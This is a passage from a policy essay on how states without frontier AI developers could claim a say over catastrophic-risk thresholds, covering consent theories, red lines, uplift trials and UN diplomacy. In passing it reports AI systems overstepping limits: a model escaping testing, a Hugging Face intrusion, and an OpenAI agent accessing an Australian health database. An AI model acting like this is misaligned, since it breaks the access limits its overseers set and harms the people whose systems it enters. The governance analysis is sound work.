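In the example, the first rule sets the threshold at the world's 1 percent, and the second sets it at the poorer state's 0.1 percent. The third rule does not help a home state like the United States much, because Kenya has no frontier developer that could put Americans at the same risk. Under the fourth, the United States could argue that Kenyans get medicines, software and trade in exchange for the risk, which is partly true.

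Under the fifth rule, which Hansson adopts as a preliminary proposal, the question becomes whether the exchange is fair. The poorer state in the example would bear 1 percent of the harm and receive 0.1 percent of the benefit. That looks unfair, but a home state could correct it either by sharing more of the benefits or by reducing the risk. The rule therefore supports a demand for fair terms without setting a maximum probability.

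### Everyone whom a decision affects

The all-affected principle is a theory of who should judge whether the terms are fair. Its best-known defence is *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, by the political philosopher Goodin (2007). Goodin points out that a democracy cannot decide by vote who may vote, because it would first need to know who may take part in that decision. Most countries decide who may vote by nationality or territory, on the reasonable assumption that people who live near each other affect each other. Goodin argues that if this is the reason, the interests matter more than the territory, and everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

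A decision can affect more people than those who must obey it. In Goodin's example, a national fishing quota binds only that country's fishermen, but it affects everyone else who fishes the same stock. Similarly, California's AI law imposes duties on developers, but people in Kenya may live with the consequences if those duties are too weak.

Goodin's version of the principle gives a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision might affect. He shows that it makes no sense to include only the people whom the decision actually affects. If OpenAI had decided not to release Astra, its release would not have endangered anyone in Nairobi, so whether people there deserved a vote would depend on how the vote came out. Goodin's version suits claims about risk well, because people at risk have a claim whether or not the catastrophe ever happens.

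But this argument is hard to limit, because the choice of what to vote on also affects people, and almost any decision could affect almost anyone. Goodin accepts that the ideal would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He considers this impossible in practice, so he falls back on international law that would compensate people for the effects of decisions made elsewhere. A government that cites Goodin in support of a vote should expect someone to point out that he settles for compensation.

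*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, agrees that Goodin's broad version of the principle is the only coherent one, but concludes that this version can't separate those who should vote from those who should not, which was the principle's original purpose. A home state could easily press the objection by asking whether Americans may vote on Kenyan farm policy if Kenyans may vote on American AI.

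The best reply is probably to give people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Americans have a small stake in Kenyan farming, while Kenyans could die in an AI catastrophe. Tännsjö thinks proportional influence fits the principle better than equal influence does if the purpose of democracy is to add up interests (*Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*). A claimant who argues this way adds to Goodin's principle and should say so.

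Goodin also thought that outsiders should not get to decide a company's internal operations, even when they feel some of the effects. A frontier developer might invoke this exception, but it is less convincing since the Hugging Face incident.

### A justification, a vote or compensation

There are many possible rights short of a veto. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that only some risks require the consent of the person exposed, and that a person who imposes a risk must sometimes compensate anyone it harms. A government that gives up on a veto could still claim a justification, a vote through a representative, or compensation.

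Buchanan and Keohane offer the most detailed support for the claim to a justification. They ask when a global institution, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), has the right to make rules that others should respect even when they dislike a particular rule. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy cannot really refuse to join such an institution. A worldwide democracy would need a shared public debate and institutions that do not exist.

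By their own standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. It should not persistently violate basic human rights, it should provide benefits people could not otherwise get, and its conduct should match its stated goals and procedures. It should also give outsiders enough information to check all this, justify its controversial policies in public, and let critics challenge even the terms of its accountability.

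Buchanan and Keohane designed this standard for international institutions, so applying it to a company or a home state is an analogy, though a revealing one. They define accountability as requiring a standard, information about whether someone has met it, and the power to penalise someone who has not. In the Astra case, other governments had a summary of OpenAI's evidence, but no part in setting the standard and no established procedure for penalising the company if it fell short. Answering to the home state would not be enough either. Buchanan and Keohane criticise the World Bank for being highly accountable to its biggest donors and much less so to the people its rules affect.

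They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who will not let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer may reasonably assume the worst. The comparison is weaker for AI, since publishing exactly how a model breaks into computers would help criminals. But that does not justify keeping the accepted level of risk, or the argument for accepting it, secret.

A serious justification would include a maximum probability, reasons for it, time for other governments to respond, and an answer to their objections. Hansson also requires sufficient reasons for exposing a particular person to a risk, beyond showing that the risk is acceptable in general. In the example, the home state can defend a 12 percent risk to its own citizens by describing what they stand to gain, but it has nothing comparable to tell people in the poorer state. A right to a justification can therefore influence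 the threshold by making some numbers very hard to defend, but the home state still chooses the number.

A represented vote, in which a government or someone else votes on a people's behalf, would affect the threshold directly but might not produce the right one. If most of the voting governments were in the poorer state's position, they might choose a limit near 0.1 percent, well below the world's 1 percent. A claimant that gains a vote may also be outvoted and have to accept a limit it considers too lax.

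Compensation is a remedy for harm, so a right to it does not by itself determine how much risk a developer may take. It could limit that risk indirectly if the developer's home state expected to pay. If that state had to cover all the harm abroad, it would weigh the full 10,000 in harm against its own benefit of 60, and so would accept a risk of at most 0.6 percent. But if it could afford only 1,000 of the 9,500 it owed, it would count only 1,500 in harm and accept a risk of up to 4 percent. A promise to pay therefore restrains the home state less as the potential disaster gets larger.

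Nozick asked how someone who takes a risk can know that he will be able to pay for the damage, and he added that money may not make up for some injuries at all. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues from this kind of worry that it is wrong to risk more damage than anyone could realistically repair. On that view, a developer could not buy permission to risk thousands of deaths by promising to compensate the survivors. This is the strongest way to connect compensation to the threshold, but it limits the size of the harm without settling how unlikely a harm must be before people may ignore it.

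### Objections to giving other states a say

Many governments do not represent their people. An autocrat might trade his country's vote on AI risk for surveillance equipment, and it would be odd to call that his people's consent. But Buchanan and Keohane note that democracies tend to be richer, so a system that gave only democracies a say could work against the world's poorest people. Their test would also disqualify China, and an agreement without China would be of limited use.

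In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) suggests a more forgiving view of representation. His principle protects interests, so when people cannot vote for themselves, as with young children, someone else can act as their guardian. A good guardian must know what those interests are and be willing to act on them. Even a dictator may meet this test better on catastrophic risk than on most subjects, since he wants his country to survive. No present government is an obvious guardian for future generations, whom Goodin also wants to include and who would lose the most from human extinction. The objection is strongest when a government demands a vote and has little force when it demands reasons, since anyone can ask for reasons without claiming to speak for a nation.

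Equal votes for states are hard to defend if people are what matter. India has about 1.4 billion inhabitants and the island state of Tuvalu about 10,000, so one vote each would give a Tuvaluan more than 100,000 times the influence of an Indian. If a catastrophe threatened everyone's life equally, the all-affected principle would support votes roughly in proportion to population, which would not help Tuvalu and would give China almost as many votes as India. Small states have a stronger argument in the right against risk, which does not depend on how many people hold it. A shared body could also use voting rules that take account of both states and populations.

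Another objection, that thresholds are a matter for experts, is only partly right. Few foreign ministries could judge whether a model can take over a hardened operating system, but experts can only estimate the risk, not settle how much of it to accept. Hansson also warns against treating experts' estimates as infallible, since the possibility that they are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk for everyone else. Suppose experts estimate a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe, but there is a 5 percent chance that their analysis is mistaken and the true figure is 10 percent. The overall risk is then about 0.5 percent, or fifty times their estimate.

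How much evidence to demand also depends on what is at stake. In another of Hansson's examples, a man checks a revolver and is satisfied that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can sensibly say no. Similarly, people abroad could accept all of a developer's test results and still want more evidence before it released the model.

The last objection is that the American government answers to American voters, who never agreed to let other countries set limits for their companies. Buchanan and Keohane reply that a democracy's right to govern itself has never been absolute; a majority may not persecute a minority, for example. They also think global institutions can help correct democracies' tendency to ignore foreigners. It also matters that American voters have not set these thresholds themselves, because their government has left that decision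 to the companies.

Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. They allow exceptions, such as when a democracy opposes an institution because that democracy is fighting an unjust war. A claimant could argue for a similar exception when a state gambles with other people's lives, although a developer's home state that sincerely believes the risk is tiny would reject the comparison. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, other states can demand reasons from the US government without its permission, but a shared body would normally need US agreement before it could set binding limits for American developers.

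## Choosing what to demand

A government with good grounds for a say over frontier AI still has to turn those grounds into a demand that a home state could accept. It might ask for a red line, such as a ban on models that help people make biological weapons, or for a risk threshold, such as a maximum 1 percent chance of catastrophe. It might instead ask for a procedural right, such as the right to receive a warning before a dangerous release, to comment on the release, or to call a meeting after an accident. These demands differ most in what a government would have to measure to check compliance.

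### Red lines

To enforce a red line, a government must be able to tell whether an AI system has done, or could do, what is forbidden. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, contrasts self-replication with "power-seeking". A system that copies itself without human approval performs an identifiable action that an inspector could look for. A ban on power-seeking is much harder to apply, because a system that obtains extra computing time to finish a user's task has also gained a little power.

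Governments that disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely can still agree on a red line, such as a rule that no company should release a tool for making plague. A red line also suits the argument from consent, since the home state cannot excuse a violation by pointing to the profits.

The OECD article would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line, but it concedes that for many current language models they probably cannot. Nobody fully understands how these models produce their answers, and people keep finding new ways to get around their safeguards. The rule would be only symbolic unless governments enforced it strictly, and strict enforcement could amount to a ban on frontier models. The article accepts this and would send developers back to design safer systems, but a home state is unlikely to agree.

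### Making a ban checkable

A foreign ministry might start by demanding that "AI must not help anyone make a biological weapon." Almost every government would sign this demand, but no inspector could check compliance because the wording doesn't specify how much help is too much, and even a microbiology textbook helps a little.

The ministry first has to decide who must obey the rule. A ban on using AI to make a biological weapon would add little, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits such weapons. A duty on the developer would apply earlier, before a model is released, so the second draft reads: "A developer must not release a model that helps anyone make a biological weapon."

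The word "helps" is also too broad. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines. One proposal would have stopped AI systems from producing any formula, molecular structure or protein sequence that someone could use to make such a weapon. That would also have obstructed vaccine research, which needs some of the same information. A third draft would be better with the OECD article's narrower phrase, "detailed, actionable assistance" to unauthorised users.

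Even this phrase leaves some cases unclear. The article suggests first defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then working through the cases in between. Explaining how vaccines work would be acceptable, for instance, while giving complete instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen would not. Specialists would then have to decide about helping someone troubleshoot an ordinary laboratory technique.

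An inspector also needs a measurement. The London experts discussed uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI. In a hypothetical trial, people with basic biology training attempt harmless tasks that require the same skills as making a weapon. One group has only the internet, and the other also has the model. The ministry allows the model to raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points.

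The size of the trial determines how large an effect it can rule out. Suppose 5 percent of the internet group and 6 percent of the model group succeed. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the true effect could be as high as 7 points. With 1,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to 2 points and the effect is probably no higher than 3. A developer that must prove its model is safe enough therefore needs the large trial, whereas it would benefit from a small, inconclusive one if a regulator had to prove that the model was dangerous.

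The last gaps concern cheating. Participants should know the best available tricks for getting round the model's safeguards, because real attackers would look for them. The inspector must also be sure that the company releases the model it tested. A digital fingerprint, recorded before the trial, would reveal any later change. The final draft might read:

> A developer may release a model only if a licensed inspector confirms that, in a trial, people with basic biology training succeeded at the test tasks at most 5 percentage points more often with the model than with the internet alone, measured at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. For the trial to count, the inspector must choose the tasks and the participants, and teach the participants the best known ways around the model's safeguards. The inspector must also confirm that the released model has the same digital fingerprint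 as the tested one. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, must run the trial without safeguards, because users can remove them.

An inspector could check this version of the rule, but it has drawbacks for the ministry. The absolute ban has become a limit of 5 points, and somebody must defend that number against those who prefer 2 or 10. A developer can now pass by adding safeguards, so the rule is closer to a capability threshold than to a red line. It also does nothing about a model stolen before release. The tasks must stay secret, so most governments would have to trust the inspector.

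### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold requires a government to measure the probability of catastrophe, and an uplift study supplies only part of that measurement. Suppose a model gives each person who tries to cause a pandemic an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of success. The model adds 0.1 percentage points to a year's risk if one person tries that year, about 1 point if ten try, and nearly 10 points if a hundred try. Nobody knows which figure is right, and the range covers most of the gap between the poorer state's limit of 0.1 percent and the home state's 12 percent in the earlier example.

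Experience will not soon show whether the catastrophic risk from AI is below a given limit, because there is no equivalent of the millions of flights that airlines can learn from. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* years, one can be 95 percent confident that its yearly probability is below 3/*n*. Confirming a limit of 1 percent a year this way would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

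Still, people abroad care about the probability of catastrophe itself. A single limit on that probability can cover pathogens, cyberattacks and dangers that nobody has thought to prohibit, while leaving developers free to choose how to meet it. The OECD article gives the example of nuclear power, where operators must show an extremely low probability of failure before they start a plant. Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD consulted nuclear and aviation specialists about thresholds at the 2025 Paris summit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which describes that discussion, notes that people do not even agree on what the different kinds of threshold mean.

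The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* argues for adopting reasonable but imperfect thresholds rather than waiting for certainty while companies proceed without any. This is sensible as long as governments use a threshold as a reason to examine a developer's risk estimate. Treating the estimate as a measurement would be dangerous, because developers hold most of the evidence and a company that wanted to release a model could choose assumptions that put it just under the limit. A government could demand that each developer publish its estimate, the range of uncertainty and the assumptions behind it. It could then challenge the assumption about how many people will try to misuse the model.

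### Procedural rights

Procedural rights need the least measurement. A ministry can check whether a notice arrived, when, and with which documents, without a laboratory or an agreed estimate of risk. The no-harm rule also already gives it a legal argument for notification and consultation.

Something must trigger the notice, however, so even a procedural right contains a small threshold. A treaty might have required OpenAI to inform other governments within three days of learning that one of its models had escaped a test. That would have changed little, because OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after discovering it. A duty to report near misses could have applied at the first signs of trouble in late May, giving other governments six weeks' warning. The trigger can be this sensitive because a false alarm does much less harm than a cancelled release.

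The weakness is that a home state can listen and go ahead anyway. It might also send a notice too late, or one too technical for the recipient to use. A right for, say, any ten states to call a meeting would stop a home state from keeping a release off the agenda, but delegates would still need to be able to attend. Zambia abstained in a UN committee vote on AI in November 2026 because developing countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

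A government with few AI specialists would probably do best to start by asking for notification, a right to convene, and one or two carefully drafted prohibitions. It could also ask home states to make companies' safety promises enforceable, as the London experts suggested. This would take few resources, but it would be worthwhile only if companies could not rewrite promises that became inconvenient.

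### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known public demand for red lines is less specific than any of these drafts. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. It chiefly calls on governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The dangers it lists include engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, manipulation, human rights violations and loss of human control. The agreement would build on companies' voluntary commitments and hold all advanced AI providers to shared thresholds.

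The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran the launch. Their release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), records the support of more than 200 prominent signatories and 70 organisations. By July 2026, that support had grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

The signatories include former presidents of Colombia, Ireland and Peru, the chief scientist of OpenAI and the security chief of Anthropic. The Chinese developer Z.ai and groups from Bangladesh, the Gambia, Nepal and Vietnam also signed. This support is unusually wide, but it comes from individuals and organisations, not governments. The former presidents can help the campaign gain access to officials, but they can no longer commit their countries to anything.

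The campaign offers examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them. Some would restrict what people do with AI:

- handing decisions to launch nuclear weapons to AI
- killing people with autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- deceiving users into thinking that they are talking to a human
- producing child sexual abuse material or manipulating children
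- manipulating large populations with superhuman powers of persuasion.

Others would restrict the systems themselves. The campaign suggests prohibiting the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and the deployment of systems that make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. Developers also could not build systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without permission, or that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them.

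The organisers leave the final list and the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped them recruit people who would have disagreed over wording, and the biological weapons example shows how much the wording matters. But a government that endorses the Call has not yet told a home state what to do. A minister could support it in public and then oppose every specific red line in a negotiation.

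### Two other appeals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the early signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right.

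The demand clearly specifies what should stop but doesn't define what would count as permission to start again, including which public must agree. On one reading, a poll of Americans would meet the condition, even though it would give Kenyans no say. A state without frontier developers that adopted this demand should add that consent must come from other countries too, and decide whether governments, parliaments or surveys would express it.

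Scientists had already proposed specific red lines through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere. Their 2024 Beijing statement included a limit on systems that replicate or evolve without human oversight. The Global Call cites this as a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists.

| Appeal | Demand | Who was represented |
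|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | Several specific red lines | Leading AI scientists, including Chinese and American ones |
| Global Call, September 2025 | An agreement on red lines, with the list left open | Prominent individuals, former leaders, company staff and civil society groups from many countries |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Tens of thousands of people, including scientists, religious leaders and politicians |

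The smallest and most expert group produced the most specific demands, but it represents people in countries without frontier developers least directly. Its scientists from the two main home states, the United States and China, agree on those demands, so a claimant can cite them when either government dismisses a red line as a foreign idea.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement that the Global Call asked for, and they had almost no time left. The campaign had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February, refine them at the Global Dialogue in July and begin treaty negotiations by the end of the year. The Delhi summit produced a declaration, but in July *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) described the summits as still dependent on informal structures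 and on whatever the host wanted to discuss.

The closest thing to an agreed red line concerns nuclear weapons. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use them. The following year the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted against it. Explaining its vote on a separate resolution about military AI, the United States objected to "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A home state can therefore accept a limit and still oppose making it an international rule.

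Autonomous weapons have had more diplomatic attention than any other item on the campaign's list. In 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution on them (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Yet the Geneva talks ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Mills (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of a treaty (*UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*).

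Demands for wider limits continued through the autumn. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His timetable runs to late 2027, well past the Global Call's deadline.

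### Which risks count as catastrophic

The campaign's examples range from nuclear war to chatbots that pretend to be human. Not everyone would call all of these catastrophic, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm would exclude many of them. At the London meeting, several experts objected to the industry's demand for quantifiable evidence. They feared that under this demand nobody would ever act on psychological harm, because it builds up slowly and varies between people.

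Sudden disasters should be treated separately because their thresholds have to be in place beforehand. A pandemic, for example, may be out of control before anyone has traced its origin. If a harm grows slowly, governments can notice it and change the rules. But slow harms can also become irreversible before people recognise them. For example, a government that uses AI to identify and imprison its critics may leave nobody able to change the rules.

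The choice of demands also affects who joins a coalition. The London experts identified seven areas of unacceptable risk, including human rights and justice, which covered political surveillance and the use of AI in courts. The Global Call later listed six areas that had come up at all its workshops. These included biological and other weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and children's safety, but not human rights and justice. A government whose citizens worry most about surveillance may find that the list barely addresses their concern.

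A state's claim over another country's developers depends mainly on whether the harm crosses borders without the affected state's consent. Harm from an escaped AI system or an engineered pathogen clearly could. A ministry that buys foreign surveillance software and uses it against its own citizens does wrong, but the exporting state did not force it to buy the software. Claimants would be wise to reserve "catastrophic" for mass harm that crosses borders, and to pursue surveillance through human rights law and export rules. This makes the thresholds easier to defend, although claimants may lose some allies.

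### Would thresholds hold poorer countries back?

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American security policy exaggerates the link between an AI system's danger and the computing power used to train it. Some military uses of AI don't require a frontier model. Ukraine's army uses modest hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, and there is a Chinese-origin dataset for training AI to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

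Gupta and Reddie think this mistake is especially harmful to the Global South. People there already face automated policing, biometric systems that exclude them from services, and imported tools for suppressing dissent. Thresholds based on computing power would not cover these harms, and could also hold back local developers, leaving their countries dependent on services from richer ones.

Part of this objection is more about export controls than safety thresholds. In January 2025 the United States introduced a system that gave close allies easy access to advanced chips and limited many other countries to quotas, though within four months it announced that it would withdraw the system. Such quotas can directly hold back a university in Nairobi, whereas a safety rule that applies only above 10^26 operations would not, because it would cover no company in a state without frontier developers.

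The rule could still become a barrier if a Kenyan company caught up, because a trial with 2,000 participants costs roughly the same for any developer and large companies can absorb the cost more easily. To reduce this burden, claimants could demand shared testing centres, funded mainly by the largest developers. They could also demand that no safety agreement restrict chip sales to developers below the threshold.

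Capability thresholds handle small but dangerous models better than compute thresholds do. A specialised biology model that gives real help with a weapon would fail the uplift trial however little computing power its makers had used. Gupta and Reddie themselves would treat a system that can design new pathogens as weaponised because of what it can do, whatever its developer intended. Their argument therefore supports changing what the threshold measures rather than abandoning thresholds.

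Catastrophic-risk thresholds will not stop a police force from misusing a camera system, and claimants should not suggest that they will. At the Barbados summit, participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips and for support for keeping frontier models under human control. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A government can make both demands, but it should decide in advance which it would give up, because a home state may offer chips in return for silence about thresholds.

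## Finding out where governments stand

A home state that offers chips in return for silence about thresholds can make the same offer to a whole coalition. The coalition will fall apart if some members wanted chips more than a say in setting the thresholds. A foreign ministry looking for allies therefore has to work out what other governments want and what they would accept instead.

Many governments now talk about AI, but a government can care about AI without wanting any limit on it. At the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights.

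### Four kinds of demand

Some governments want stricter limits on frontier AI. Others want a part in writing the rules, however strict those turn out to be. Many want access to the technology, through chips, models, training or money. A few want to avoid early regulation.

A hypothetical offer can help show what a government wants. Suppose the United States gave a country all the technology and money it asked for, but changed nothing about how American developers decide to release their models. A government that mainly wanted access would be satisfied, but one that wanted limits or a seat in those decisions would still object, and that objection is its claim over the threshold.

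Suppose the United States adopted a strict limit on its own, without offering other countries help or a vote. That would satisfy a government that wanted stricter limits, but not one that wanted a say in setting them.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. The table applies the first offer to ten of them. The answers in the last column are judgements, since no government has received such an offer.

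| Government | What its representatives asked for | Would technology and money be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | No |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had a chance to shape | No |
| Pakistan | Slower frontier development, if this does not let a few countries or companies control access | Not by themselves |
| South Africa | An African stake in making the rules, and more processing of African minerals in Africa | Only in part |
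| DR Congo | A part in writing standards, and a fund to build up skills and infrastructure | Only in part |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, training and affordable access | Probably |
| South Korea | A global AI hub, so that no country misses the basic benefits | Probably |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models | Probably |
| Nigeria | Use of AI in health, farming and education, without "paranoia" | Probably |
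| Argentina | No regulation in advance, and limited liability for companies using AI agents | It wants freedom more than help |

The eleventh, Japan, pointed to existing rules. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi highlighted the Hiroshima AI Process, through which Japan and other governments wrote voluntary principles and a code of conduct for generative AI. Jahangir and Hendrix give only a sentence or two from each speech, so a government that seems to ignore catastrophic risk in these excerpts may have discussed it elsewhere.

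### Reading the speeches

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the clearest claim to a seat. She argued that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her argument is close to the all-affected principle, and supplying Barbados with chips would not meet her demand. But the principle doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, so Barbados could lose a vote on a threshold and still have had what Mottley asked for.

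Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took the calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but warned that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He was stating a condition for limits, though the warning alone could be mistaken for opposition to them. A pause on more dangerous models that left Pakistan free to use the existing ones would probably meet this condition, but a licensing system run by a few American and Chinese companies would not. Pakistan could be a more dependable ally than a government that praises safety in general terms, because other states know what would lose its support.

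Two ministers from the Democratic Republic of Congo made different demands on the same day. Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka told the General Assembly that the digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide". She backed a proposed fund to build developing countries' capacity and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. At the Security Council, Foreign Minister Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner objected that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report. A generous fund would meet most of the prime minister's demand but none of the foreign minister's, so an ally should find out which minister will instruct the delegation.

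In a speech, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, demanded both an African stake in the rules and more industry based on African minerals. President Cyril Ramaphosa had signed a joint appeal for control of frontier models three days earlier. That makes South Africa's interest in thresholds much more credible than it would be from the speech alone, which could be about industrial policy.

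Nigeria's Vice President Kashim Shettima, speaking on behalf of President Bola Tinubu, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Yet Nigeria joined the Seoul statement and is drafting unusually demanding duties for AI providers. These positions may be consistent, since a government can resent foreign warnings that might delay its access to AI and still want legal power over the foreign companies that sell it. Nigeria might therefore refuse to support a pause but support requiring developers to report dangerous abilities.

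India is a harder case for states seeking a say over thresholds. Its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. That principle protects India from American rules, but the United States could also use it to protect OpenAI from foreign ones. India also joined the Seoul statement, so another government could ask Jaishankar whether the right he described covers a model that endangers people abroad. If he says it does not, India could support a threshold without abandoning that principle.

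Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, is the most direct opponent in the group. He objected that government control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create, and he promised not to regulate "preemptively". A catastrophic-risk threshold has to be set before the catastrophe, so adopting one would break that promise however it was worded. Limited liability for companies that operate AI agents would also leave victims to bear more of the cost of an accident.

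At the other end, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called a common international legal framework long overdue and urged states to move faster towards a UN convention. A convention could contain strict thresholds or none, so this would mean little by itself. But Türkiye's foreign minister also signed the appeal that Ramaphosa supported. Of the eleven governments, only Türkiye and South Africa are on the appeal's original list of signatories.

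### The Call for Control

The appeal that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September, the day before the general debate began, is the closest thing to a joint claim over thresholds. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text and lists the first 22 signatories.

News reports disagree about how many countries this represents. Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission, while Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, wrote of 22 countries. The 22 people on the original list represent 20 countries and the Commission, since they include Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Another country may have joined by the time Stanciuc wrote on 22 September, since the Call stayed open to other leaders. A ministry that needs the current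 total should ask Oslo or Helsinki rather than rely on press counts.

The 20 countries are Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain, Moldova, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No country from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed at the launch, so Barbados and Pakistan are not on the list. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing.

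The signatories made one demand each of companies, governments and UN members. The most relevant here is their demand that UN members "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

With these words, 20 governments accepted that a model's dangerous abilities can concern states other than the developer's home state. None of the eleven speeches goes that far in the passages Jahangir and Hendrix quote. A state claiming a say can cite this wording to Germany or Canada if either later treats a threshold as an internal American matter.

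But the signatories asked for a meeting rather than a decision, and they didn't say who would set the thresholds. Stanciuc's summary refers to "agreed-upon thresholds", though the Call doesn't use the word "agreed". If the thresholds were the companies' own, OpenAI could avoid a meeting by redefining "Critical". If the institution's power to set standards included thresholds, other states would gain a real say in them. The wording allows either reading, which probably helped attract signatures.

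It also matters when a threshold counts as crossed. OpenAI first warned about Astra 27 days before the release, but found that the model had reached Critical only two days before it. If only that finding could have triggered a meeting, delegates from Nairobi would hardly have had time to read the evidence and reach New York. A claimant that supports the Call should therefore ask that states meet as soon as a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

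The Call is also vague about which states would attend. A meeting of only the countries that already have strong AI institutes would satisfy its wording, but not Mottley's demand. Mills reports that the new body might be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The signatories named no model, so governments can still try to influence the choice.

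The signatories want companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing before release. But a company that writes its own protocol can also rewrite it, so the testing would be mandatory only if a government required it.

The signatories want governments to set common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The last request looks like a claim to technology or funds, but it also supports a claim over thresholds, because Kenya cannot dispute OpenAI's finding about a model unless someone it trusts can test the model. So when a government asks for money, it helps to ask what the money would buy. Chips for local start-ups would do little for its influence over thresholds, whereas a testing team or plane tickets for delegates could do a lot.

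On 23 September, two days after the launch, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The incident fell far short of a catastrophe, but it is better evidence of an externality than the Hugging Face break-in because the developer and the victim were in different countries. The same day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. France arranged the meeting, where the White House science adviser warned against any drift towards "global governance".

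### The Paris Declaration

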